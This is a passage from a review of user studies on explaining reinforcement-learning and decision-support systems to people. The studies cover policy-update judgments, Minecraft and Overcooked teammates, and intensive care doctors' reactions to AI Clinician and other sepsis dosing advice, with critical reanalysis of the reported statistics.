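When plants retrain a controller, operators have to decide whether the new version is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people can tell. Its 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected the moves they disagreed with. The software then proposed another policy from a small set of trained ones, choosing the one that agreed best with the corrections. Participants could accept or reject the new policy in each of five rounds.

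The researchers warned all participants that an update could make the agent worse. Three groups saw the old and new policies side by side. The first group saw them on the board they had just corrected, the second on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and received every update automatically.

In the control group, 65% of updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards, so a participant who accepted every update would have been right about two-thirds of the time, much like the first operator in the invented example. The skill lies in rejecting harmful updates. The group that saw the board they had corrected rejected them only 42% of the time, while the group that saw the board with the largest difference rejected them 72.7% of the time.

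Replaying the corrected board did help people judge whether the agent had improved on that board. Participants also rated it significantly higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. Overall satisfaction was about the same for all three kinds of comparison, so researchers could not have used it to identify which comparison best protected people from bad updates. Similarly, people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy in the goal identification experiment.

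At the end, participants chose whether to play a round for a bonus themselves or let the agent play it. Among those who had seen the boards with the largest differences, people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than people who didn't, a difference not found in the other groups. This is the best evidence in these experiments that an explanation helped people calibrate their trust, although the right choice also depended on how well each person could play. The group that saw the largest differences let the agent play significantly more often than the random-board group, but not significantly more often than the other two groups.

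The p-values for accepting and rejecting updates may be too small because, judging from the test statistics, Solomon and colleagues seem to have treated several choices by the same person as independent. The gap between 42% and 72.7% is still large. A plant could copy the method by simulating the old and new controllers on many setpoint changes and showing the operator the change where their scores differ most. But the software can only find that case if it has the right reward function. One extreme case could also mislead the operator, since an update might do badly there and better everywhere else.

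### First impressions and programming experience

An operator's opinion of a controller may depend on whether they first see it succeed or fail. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, showed 231 people a one-minute video of a simulated car on a motorway. The same policy drove the car in both versions of the video, but in one the car reached a finish line and in the other it crashed. Participants who saw the crash had a significantly worse attitude to the agent afterwards, but they were no worse at using an explanation to predict its behaviour.

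People could reasonably treat a crash as evidence about the policy, but the two groups formed different attitudes to the same policy because each had seen only one run. A process engineer who first sees the tank controller during an inverse response might form a similarly lasting dislike, and an explanation might improve their predictions without changing that dislike.

Participants predicted the car's next moves in four short clips, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation was a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of the text, or a short program. All four explanations contained the same rules. People with the tree got about one more clip right out of four than people with either kind of text. But participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree.

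The less computer science experience participants had, the better they did with the simplified text relative to the tree and the program. Participants with more experience also saw less advantage in text over the program. A plant might therefore need one format for its control engineers and another for its operators, and shouldn't choose either based on which one people like. However, only 46 participants reported any experience, and they rated it themselves.

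None of the formats significantly changed trust. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest that people watching a simulation may not feel the consequences of trusting a car. They also took the policy from a collection of rules that people had written instead of training one, and a neural network might not fit into a tree with three levels of questions.

### Building a house with an agent

In the experiments so far, people could study an explanation at their own pace. An agent that gives advice, such as one that recommends drug doses to doctors, also allows this because it waits for an answer. But an agent working as a teammate doesn't wait, so reading an explanation takes time away from the job.

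Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, measured this drawback in the building game Minecraft. A person and an agent had to build a house from 89 objects as fast as possible. The agent could gather materials and craft parts, but only the person could build. Each participant built the house three times with an agent: once without explanations, once with short messages about what the agent was doing, and once with the agent's decision tree on the screen.

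In a separate experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions when it was interrupted. The status messages and the tree both helped them understand the agent's current decisions, but only the tree helped them predict its next ones. If better understanding always improved teamwork, people shown the tree should have built the fastest.

The 30 people who built a house with the agent had also built it alone. Their solo times fell into two clusters, which the researchers labelled 17 experts and 13 novices. Novices finished significantly faster with status messages than with no explanation or with the decision tree. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when shown both the agent's guess about what they were doing and its policy than when shown only the policy.

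Paleja and colleagues suspect that the explanations distracted experts, who could already anticipate a cooperative agent well enough. This fits the results, but they didn't test it directly, for instance by tracking where experts looked. They also found the two clusters after collecting the data, so the difference needs to be confirmed in another experiment. The "experts" were fast Minecraft players aged 18 to 23, but their skill at the task makes them closer to domain experts than most participants in this literature.

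Although the tree made nobody faster, experts and novices, taken together, rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent without explanations. The tree also raised trust among people who saw only the agent's own policy. The researchers had programmed all three agents identically and only told participants that they were different, so the higher ratings did not reflect a better agent.

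The researchers wrote the agent's policy by hand as decision trees with four leaves each, and tuned them with 30 other players to make the agent helpful. The explanation was therefore completely faithful and small enough to read during play, whereas few learned policies offer either advantage.

An agent can be trained to learn a readable decision tree, but this can make it a worse partner. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soups together. Teams did better with an agent whose policy people couldn't read than with one that had learned a tree. Letting people edit the tree between rounds helped, but every learned agent did worse than a simple cooperative rule the researchers had written.

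### A learned policy that announces its plans

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, also used Overcooked, with an agent that had learned its policy. One part of the agent, the manager, chose among twelve subtasks such as "place onion in pot", and another part carried out the moves. The software turned the manager's choices into sentences, so it didn't need a separate model to explain the network.

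A pilot test with eight students showed that announcing every choice was confusing, because the manager chose again at every time step and often changed its selection. The final version gave explanations only at certain moments, such as when the human was in the way, and at most once every six seconds. Of the 38 participants, 14 played without explanations, 14 saw them as text and 10 heard them spoken. Each played four rounds of 80 seconds.

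Participants without explanations scored 125 points on average, and those with explanations scored 114. The difference was not significant (p = 0.136). Speech and text led to almost the same scores, and neither was significantly more demanding than the other.

People who heard the explanations felt less of a bond with the agent. They rated the bond 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.26 among people who read the explanations and 4.65 among people who received none. The result remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing 13 scales. They think speech made the agent seem like a partner making promises, which it then broke whenever the manager changed its decision. One participant who read the text also noticed that the agent often announced one thing and did another, but several others in that group overlooked the messages until late in the experiment.

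If this interpretation is right, the weaker bond was partly justified, because the agent was equally changeable in all three groups and the people who heard its announcements had the best chance to notice. The tank controller has the same weakness, because it chooses new voltages every 20 seconds and has no plan to announce. An announcement such as "I'm slowing pump 1 to bring Tank 2 down" could be out of date one step later. A simulator's forecast of the water levels would be safer than a statement of intent.

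This finding needs replication despite its small p-value, for two reasons. The voices came from participants' own browsers and varied in quality, so some people may simply have disliked the voice they heard. And in a shorter version of the paper, published as a conference abstract, Fernandes and Sardinha reported no significant effects on any of these ratings.

### Whether explanations speed up learning

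The Overcooked experiment was too small to show that explanations make no difference to performance. Fernandes and Sardinha calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.86 standard deviations. That calculation fits a one-sided test. With the two-sided tests they report, the effect would have to be nearly one standard deviation for them to have the same chance of detecting it. If explanations changed scores by half a standard deviation, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about 30% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 128 people, split into two equal groups.

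A 95% confidence interval for the difference in average score, calculated from the published figures, runs from 25 points worse with explanations to about 4 points better. Explanations may have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely for players like these, most of whom were experienced gamers. A moderate loss, like the one among Minecraft experts, fits the data well.

Over the four rounds, scores rose by 11.2 points per round with speech, 8.0 with text and 4.6 without explanations. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations help people adapt to an agent faster without raising the level they eventually reach. Explanations would then suit a plant, where new operators could use them to learn how a controller behaves and experienced ones could turn them off.

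The evidence for this reading is weak. The difference between players with and without explanations was not significant (p = 0.087). The conference abstract reported even weaker evidence (p = 0.158) and a rise of 5.4 points per round for players without explanations. The change in the figures is consistent with adding a single player whose scores fell.

Scores may also have risen faster with explanations because those players started lower. If the average scores cover all four rounds, as they appear to, straight lines through them would run from about 118 to 132 points without explanations and from about 100 to 128 with them. On these figures, players with explanations began about 18 points behind and finished about 4 behind. The messages may have distracted these players until they learned to ignore them, or the groups may have differed by chance.

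The experiment also can't show where scores would have levelled off, because participants played for less than six minutes in total. A longer experiment could continue until scores stop rising and then switch the explanations off. Scores should then fall for players who depended on the explanations, but not for those who had learned how the agent behaves.

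## Experiments with intensive care doctors

Few participants in the experiments so far did the task for a living, but in three others, researchers asked intensive care doctors to choose drug doses for patients with sepsis and showed them a computer's advice. Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors can raise it with intravenous fluids or with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can be fatal, but nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient.

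### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI Clinician, which suggests doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. It learned from the records of about 17,000 intensive care admissions in Boston, without trying any doses on patients. This is offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of past decisions.

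The researchers cut each record into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar ones, and each group became a state. The actions were the 25 combinations of five fluid ranges and five vasopressor ranges. By counting what had happened to patients in each state after each action, the researchers estimated the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The reward was positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if not. The best policy then follows from Q-values that satisfy

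$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

The software found that policy by calculating the value of every state under a trial policy, switching each state to its best action, and repeating until nothing changed.

The 750 states and 25 actions need only 18,750 Q-values, which fit in a table, so no neural network was involved. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a deep version by Raghu and colleagues, who trained a network to choose among 25 combinations of the same two drugs, but the experiments with doctors didn't use that version.

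Some results from these experiments should still apply to deep policies. Doctors see a suggested dose and perhaps a few lines of explanation whether the dose came from a table or a network, so they could react similarly to unexpected advice. Results about the explanations are harder to transfer. The AI Clinician gives the same advice for all patients in a group, so researchers can explain that advice by describing the group. A network has no such groups and can recommend different doses for any two patients.

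The AI Clinician also shares the tank controller's main difficulty, that a good action can look bad at first. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues argue that doctors often give too much fluid, which improves blood pressure but harms the organs and reduces survival. For this reason, they chose 90-day survival as the reward. On average, their policy gives less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors did. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment it suggests. In the other 237, the suggested treatment was less common, although the researchers had excluded treatments that doctors almost never gave. A doctor using the system would therefore sometimes have to decide whether advice that few colleagues would have given was an insight or an error.

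### Doses with and without an explanation

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested how the AI Clinician's advice affected the prescriptions of 86 intensive care doctors. Three of the five researchers had helped to build the system. Each doctor saw 16 patient records on a computer, four of them for practice, and prescribed both drugs for the next hour. Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each: the record alone, the record with the range of doses that doctors had given to similar patients, the record with the AI Clinician's suggestion, and the record with the suggestion and an explanation.

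The researchers compared the doses with those that other doctors chose for the same patients from the record alone:

| Additional information | Fluid shift (ml/h) | p | Vasopressor shift (mcg/kg/min) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The suggestion changed what doctors prescribed, but the explanation had no measurable further effect. The sizes of the shifts are harder to interpret because a difference of 50 ml/h counted as 50 in either direction. Two groups of doctors who ignored all advice would still show some shift, because doctors differ in what they prescribe. This may be why a shift of 70 ml/h was not significant. The real effect of the advice on fluid is probably smaller than 90 ml/h.

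Advice also didn't consistently make doctors' doses more similar. Doses varied less between doctors when the suggested dose was lower than what they would otherwise have given, and more when it was higher. A hospital that bought such a system to standardise treatment could see more variation for some patients.

Afterwards, doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 2.22 among doctors in training and 1.97 among senior doctors. They didn't correlate with how closely a doctor had followed the explained advice, so doctors who called the explanations useless were influenced about as much as the others. Lay participants' ratings had also been a poor guide to what they learned from explanations. Attitudes to AI didn't predict how closely doctors followed the advice either. Nagendran and colleagues say that clinical experience didn't predict it, but they report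 p = 0.047 for vasopressors, just under the usual threshold for significance. That correlation was tiny, and they hadn't corrected for running many tests.

The experiment measured how much the system influenced the doctors' prescriptions, not how well the doctors understood the explanation. Nobody asked them what it meant or what the system would suggest for a slightly different patient. The experiment also had no correct doses for comparison, so the results can't show whether the advice or the explanation improved prescriptions. A good explanation could leave the average shift in prescriptions unchanged if it persuaded doctors to accept sound advice and reject unsound advice.

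### Five readings that may not be the reason

The explanation was a list of five of the patient's readings, described as feature importance. The AI Clinician assigns a patient to the group whose average readings are closest overall to the patient's own. The researchers ranked the patient's readings by how close each was to the group's average and showed the top five, rather than calculating Shapley values. They reasoned that the group's treatment suits a patient best when the patient is typical of the group.

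This ranking can leave out the reading that decided the matter. The example below uses invented numbers, in standard deviations from the average patient, and only three readings and two groups:

| Reading | Patient | Group A average | Squared gap | Group B average | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
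| Blood pressure | −1.5 | −2.1 | 0.36 | 0.3 | 3.24 |
| Total | | | 0.37 | | 3.24 |

The patient goes into group A because of low blood pressure. Potassium is equally close to both averages, so it has no effect on the choice, and temperature slightly favours group B. But the ranking for group A puts potassium first, temperature second and blood pressure last. With more than 40 readings and room for five, blood pressure might not appear at all.

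Several doctors commented that the listed readings did not seem physiologically plausible as reasons for the dose. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox here, because AI may find patterns that doctors don't recognise, and an accurate explanation of such a pattern would seem implausible. That is possible, but the ranking method is a simpler reason for the doctors' comments. A doctor who was told that potassium was the reason for a vasopressor dose, when the patient's blood pressure was dangerously low, would be right to object. Komorowski and colleagues had conceded in 2019 that a different importance measure, which they used to compare the whole policy with doctors' decisions, did not explain the advice for individual patients.

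Nagendran and colleagues offer other possible reasons why the explanation had no extra effect. Most doctors may already have trusted the plain suggestion as much as they ever would. The explanation may have been too basic to persuade anyone. Or doctors may have tired of the repeated decisions and settled early into a habit of using or ignoring the explanation. They took about 80 seconds per patient with or without it, which is consistent with either ignoring it or reading it quickly. Researchers could test the first possibility by looking at patients for whom the plain suggestion had little influence, since an explanation would have more room to help there. The result is weak evidence against explanations in general, because this one may not have contained the reason for the dose.

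### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) moved the task into a room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight doctors each assessed six patients. They prescribed both drugs, saw the advice on a large screen, and could then change their doses. They also said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the advice automatically.

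The researchers wrote the advice themselves rather than taking it from a real system. For each doctor, four patients had safe suggestions and two had unsafe ones, with extreme doses of one or both drugs. In a pilot, other doctors had agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe suggestions and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for unsafe suggestions, but that figure also counts cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the suggestion. Doctors asked for a senior opinion after 36% of safe suggestions, so the comparable figure for safe suggestions is at least 36% rather than 29%. The difference is still large, which shows that doctors can recognise dangerous doses.

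The advice had some pull even so. The researchers measured it as the fraction of the distance that a doctor moved towards the suggested dose:

$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{suggested dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

A doctor who first chose 200 ml/h, saw a suggestion of 400 and settled on 250 would score 0.25, having moved a quarter of the way to the suggestion. This fraction did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, but the same fraction means a bigger change in dose when the suggestion is extreme, because it is further from the doctor's first choice. Vasopressor doses moved by 0.08 mcg/kg/min on average after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. The doctors who moved most after unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for help, which would reduce the danger in a ward where help is available.

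For one of the two unsafe suggestions, the nurse also tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the suggested treatment to allowing it. The sample is too small to estimate how often this would happen, but a colleague's comments about the system can affect a patient's treatment, as can the information on its screen.

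### Where the doctors looked

The screen showed four explanations at once. One described in words how much higher the suggested action's Q-value was than those of the alternatives. Another gave the predicted change in short-term mortality. A third listed the five most important readings, and the fourth listed the three past patients who had most influenced the system's learning. Researchers have used all these types of explanation with reinforcement learning, and together they covered more of what a doctor might ask than the list of readings in the earlier experiment.

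In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where doctors looked during the same sessions that Festor and colleagues describe. Festor and colleagues call the eye-tracking paper a sister manuscript, and its 19 participants are the half of the 38 doctors whose glasses recorded usable data. The two papers therefore provide evidence from 38 doctors, not 57.

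The doctors glanced at each of the four explanations between 3.3 and 6.1 times as often as its size on the screen would predict. The explanation showing past patients drew the most glances relative to its size, but doctors rated it the least useful, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. It may have drawn glances because it took longer to read than a chart. The amount of looking did not correlate with the usefulness rating for any of the four. Overall, doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4, much better than the list of readings in the earlier experiment.

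Doctors paid more attention to the screen when the advice was unsafe, with about 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one place) compared with 704 when it was safe. The researchers attribute almost all of the increase to the suggestion itself, but their figures allow for a larger contribution from the explanations. Fixations on explanations averaged 75 with safe advice and 94 with unsafe advice. If these are averages per explanation, as they seem to be, the four explanations together account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference.

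The researchers concluded that explanations did not appear to protect doctors from unsafe advice. But the experiment couldn't have shown much of a benefit, because every doctor saw explanations and nobody knows how many would have stopped the unsafe doses without them. The explanations for a given patient were also identical whether the suggested dose was safe or unsafe, so a doctor who studied them closely would have found no new sign of the fault, except perhaps that they didn't fit the dose.

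Doctors didn't need an explanation to spot these errors. They had just chosen their own doses, so an extreme suggestion stood out. After an unsafe suggestion, they didn't look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin, which suggests that they recognized it from the dose alone.

An explanation would matter more when advice is unusual but right. A system that does better than doctors on average must sometimes disagree with them, and it will sometimes be wrong when it does. The researchers call this a "mysterious oracle dilemma". They deliberately chose unsafe doses that were far from normal practice, so a doctor who stopped every surprising suggestion would have done well in this experiment. But that doctor would also reject surprising suggestions that could save a patient.

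### Advice drawn from similar patients

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, chose cases in which the right treatment was not obvious. In an earlier study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, critical care clinicians had found AI input unwelcome for fairly routine decisions. The new experiment used written descriptions of six complex patients. The 228 American critical care doctors who completed it each treated four to six of these patients, one without AI advice.

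The advice came from software built on a transformer, the type of deep network behind most language models. The transformer learned which patients resemble each other by restoring patient records that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. For each new patient, the software found 100 similar cases, grouped them by the treatment given over the next four hours, and calculated what share of each group died in hospital. It didn't use reinforcement learning, because it compared death rates rather than learning a policy or planning a sequence of treatments. None of the three experiments tested advice from a deep reinforcement learning policy, since the AI Clinician used a table and the advice in the simulated ward was invented.

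Each doctor received advice in one of three formats. Recommended Treatment showed only the treatment with the lowest death rate. Options to Consider showed the two or three treatments with the lowest rates, and Options to Avoid showed the one to three with the highest. The researchers expected the two lists to leave doctors more room for their own reasoning. Five experienced specialists who hadn't seen the advice rated every possible treatment for each patient from 1 to 7. A doctor's decision counted as optimal if the chosen treatment had the highest rating for that patient.

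| Advice | Optimal decisions | If doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Sivaraman and colleagues emphasise that doctors shown a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. However, the right-hand column is a simulation, and no group of doctors always followed the system. Doctors who ignored every recommendation would also have done better than the system, with about 47% of decisions optimal. It is more useful to compare doctors shown a single recommendation (56.3%) with those given no advice (47.1%), and that difference was not significant (p = 0.077). No format led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice.

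The single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than Options to Avoid (p = 0.002). In the planned analysis, which compared the full ratings from 1 to 7, the same difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). The single recommendation probably does lead to better decisions, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the more prominent p-value.

Doctors often used a recommendation without accepting it completely. Treatments varied in fluids and vasopressors, and the researchers counted a choice as adjacent if it matched the recommendation on one and was one step away on the other. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of doctors who saw it chose an adjacent treatment, compared with 25.5% of unaided doctors (p = 0.09). Adjacent choices were optimal far more often than choices further away. The researchers conclude that doctors turned weak advice into better plans,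 probably because disagreeing with it made them reconsider the patient. Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder or reassess the case, and five of them had received the single recommendation.

The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on six patients and on an analysis the researchers added after collecting the data. If the best treatment for these patients happened to be close to the poor recommendation, doctors who moved towards the recommendation would have made better decisions without reconsidering anything. Doctors who saw a recommendation were also more likely to choose that exact treatment than unaided doctors were (26.8% compared with 8.0%), and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

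Longer lists gave doctors more information but didn't help them. Some were frustrated by seeing several conflicting options with similar support, and 23 said they would rather see what to do than what to avoid. When Options to Avoid wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share of doctors choosing that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Yet doctors rated the three formats about equally usable, so usability ratings alone would not have shown which format led to better decisions.

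The experiment compared formats of advice and had no condition with a fuller explanation. The single recommendation came with a short note that it had the lowest risk among 100 similar patients. Of the 158 doctors who wrote comments, 23 wanted a causal explanation of the advice, and 10 wanted to know which clinical features the system used. Wanting a causal explanation is reasonable, because a low death rate doesn't show that the treatment worked. In one published example, the system recommends stopping fluids and gradually withdrawing vasopressors. Doctors do this with patients who are already recovering and would probably survive anyway. The researchers compared patients with similar severity scores to reduce this problem, but these scores can't capture everything a doctor saw at the bedside.

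### Single decisions and continuing care

In all three experiments, doctors made either one decision per patient or one decision and a revision. On a ward, a doctor can give some fluid, see how the patient responds and adjust the treatment. The AI Clinician learned from sequences of such decisions, but no doctor in these experiments saw what happened after following its advice, so they couldn't learn over several weeks when to rely on it.

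This also leaves out a problem specific to reinforcement learning. The AI Clinician's Q-value for a dose estimates how the patient will fare if all later doses follow the system's suggestions. A doctor who accepts one suggestion, adapts the next and rejects the third is following a different policy, so that Q-value doesn't apply. If doctors usually adapt advice, as Sivaraman and colleagues found, an explanation based on Q-values could lead them to expect a benefit that the patient won't receive.

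The doctors' task was unusual too. Festor and colleagues note that intensive care doctors normally set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the nurse to adjust the hourly dose. Even the simulated ward lacked the interruptions and competing demands of a real one, and the doctors there had as much time as they wanted. Under pressure, they might skip the explanations or accept a dose they would otherwise question.

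The participants were volunteers, many of them from research hospitals, and may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues. The researchers also could not observe how doctors reached their decisions. Doses and eye movements don't show what a doctor took an explanation to mean, which is one reason to interview clinicians as well. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) reports interviews with clinicians about advice from the AI Clinician.

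The main limitation of these experiments is that no patient's health was at stake, so they can't show whether advice or explanations save lives. Festor and colleagues cite an alert system for kidney injury that had performed well on past records but made patients' outcomes worse when hospitals used it. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment and needed testing on new patients first.

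## Interviews, expert ratings and reports from practice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while they treated sepsis patients with advice from a retrained version of the AI Clinician. Thinking aloud can show what clinicians make of the system's explanations, which can't be learned from the doses they prescribe.

### Thinking aloud with a sepsis adviser

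The clinicians, 15 of them senior doctors, all worked for one academic hospital system in the eastern United States. In video calls of 20 to 50 minutes, each assessed four patients from past records and decided whether to raise, lower or maintain each patient's fluids and vasopressors. They saw no advice for the first patient and a sentence with recommended doses for the second. For the third, they saw the sentence and a chart of the five most important readings. For the fourth, a different chart ranked five possible treatments by the AI's score and showed how often doctors had given each one to similar patients.

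To make the chart of readings, the researchers trained extra models to predict which of the 750 groups a patient belonged to, then used Shapley values to find the readings that most influenced those predictions. This improves on the list in the dosing experiment, which could leave out the reading that put a patient in a group. But the chart covers only the sorting of patients into groups and doesn't explain why the AI Clinician recommends a particular dose for a group. The researchers considered methods designed for reinforcement learning, but most needed either a different kind of training or an accurate model of how patients respond.

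Some clinicians were confused because the chart didn't give the reason for the advice. One asked why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, would be a reason to give fluids rather than vasopressors, and went against the advice. Another had assumed that the advice depended on the pressure in a large vein, didn't find that reading on the chart, and spent extra effort guessing where the recommendation came from. Both had noticed that the reason was missing, which an observer could mistake for difficulty with explanations.

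Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the chart of readings than with the sentence alone. They also said it did more for their confidence, by 1.08 points. Both differences were significant, but the smaller gains from the ranked treatments were not. But when clinicians rated their confidence in each decision directly, the displays made no significant difference. Clinicians also found cases with the ranked treatments harder than cases without AI. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so some of the higher ratings may reflect growing familiarity with the tool.

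The explanations had no visible effect on the decisions. Clinicians chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time with each display, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen its advice. With 24 decisions per display, that gap is about two decisions. The recordings revealed larger differences between individuals, whom the researchers sorted into four groups:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions with advice | Advice had no influence | Clinician switched fully to the advice |
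|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Trust | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The clinicians who negotiated accepted only part of the advice. One agreed with the overall plan and was happy to let the AI decide how much fluid to give. Another accepted a vasopressor in principle but would have tried fluids first and waited a couple of hours. The three clinicians in the "consider" group either followed the advice completely or ignored it, depending on how sure they were. Those who ignored it sometimes still came to doubt their own decision, though they didn't change it. Seniority didn't seem to determine how clinicians responded, and both clinicians in the "trust" group were senior doctors.

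Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiating the closest to appropriate reliance, because the clinicians who negotiated saw several plausible treatments and had specific reasons for overriding parts of the advice. That is reasonable, but the study can't show that negotiating led to better treatments, because nobody knew which treatments were right.

The researchers also found it odd that clinicians given advice moved away from the choice most unaided senior doctors made, but not to the AI's choice. Only six of the 36 decisions that differed from the majority's matched the AI's. This is partly because the majority and the AI agreed on two of the four patients, so any clinician who disagreed with the majority on those patients also disagreed with the AI.

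### Asking for a trial first

Several clinicians said they would decide whether to trust the tool before using it, by reading how its developers had built and tested it. One wanted a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* showing better outcomes. Two suggested a randomised trial, and two others would have been satisfied with checking whether patients did better when doctors accepted the advice. That comparison could mislead, because doctors may accept advice more readily for patients who are easier to treat.

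Asking for evidence from patient outcomes makes sense when a system's advice departs from normal practice, because only outcomes can show whether following that advice helps patients. An explanation can show which readings mattered or what the system predicts, but if the system learned a false pattern from old records, a faithful explanation will describe that pattern.

However, a trial would be hard to run because it can't test the advice unless clinicians follow it, and they won't follow it until a trial supports it. Negotiation adds to the difficulty because clinicians may follow only part of a recommendation. If a doctor gives the recommended fluid but delays the vasopressor by two hours, researchers have to decide whether the patient received the AI's treatment.

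Many objections concerned the AI system itself rather than its explanations, and a clearer chart would not have resolved them. Eleven clinicians said they would next examine the patient at the bedside, for example by using ultrasound or raising the patient's legs to see whether fluid would help, but the AI had no access to such tests. Its dose categories also seemed strange. When the AI recommended 75 ml of fluid over four hours, one clinician said it was "like sprinkling water on her". Some wouldn't commit to a risky treatment for four hours, the interval at which the system gives advice. Eight expected the AI to follow the published guidelines and lost confidence when it didn't.

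### Engineers and gamers as judges

The closest evidence on how process engineers judge explanations comes from a study of a controller that doesn't learn. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) explains the moves of model predictive control, which uses a model of the plant to predict the next few hours, calculates the best series of moves, makes the first one and then starts again.

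Such a controller raises the same difficulty as the water tanks, because the reason for a move may lie in the future. In one example, a greenhouse is at a comfortable 21.9 °C at 07:45 when the controller turns on the heating. The explanation is that without heating the temperature would fall to 17.5 °C by 10:30, below the comfort range, while with heating it would be 20.2 °C. The software finds such reasons by checking which limits constrain the controller and recalculating what would happen without the move. A language model then writes up the result.

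Four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists rated explanations of control policies for a greenhouse, a building and a chemical plant. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages were 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness. These averages are close to the midpoint of 3, especially the one for usefulness, and they combine the engineers' ratings with those of people who don't run plants.

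The raters also disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for accuracy. Naagarajan and colleagues suggest that theorists want mathematical rigour while practitioners want something simple to act on. If so, ratings from a plant's own operators would be more informative for that plant than the average rating.

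Raters were more favourable to the new method when they compared methods directly. When asked which explanation would better support decisions in a live control room, they preferred the new one to LIME in 62% of comparisons and to Shapley-based scores in 67%. LIME and Shapley scores cover only current readings and can't include a forecast, so it is surprising that the new method wasn't preferred more often.

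An engineer who gave a low mark for accuracy may have understood the explanation and found it wrong, so the middling ratings don't show that the raters had trouble understanding. The greenhouse explanations scored only 0.478 on an automated scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with reference reasons written by people. Nobody tested what the raters could predict or do with the explanations. The method also needs access to the controller's objectives and limits in mathematical form, so its developers leave learned policies for future work.

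Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, explained a learned policy to people skilled in its task, but the task was a strategy game. They recruited eight players from a graduate student mailing list, each with more than seven years' experience of such games. Their software estimates how the number of each type of unit affects the numbers of the others and draws these effects as a graph. An arrow might show that more barracks lead to more light units. The software draws one graph for whole games and another for a single moment.

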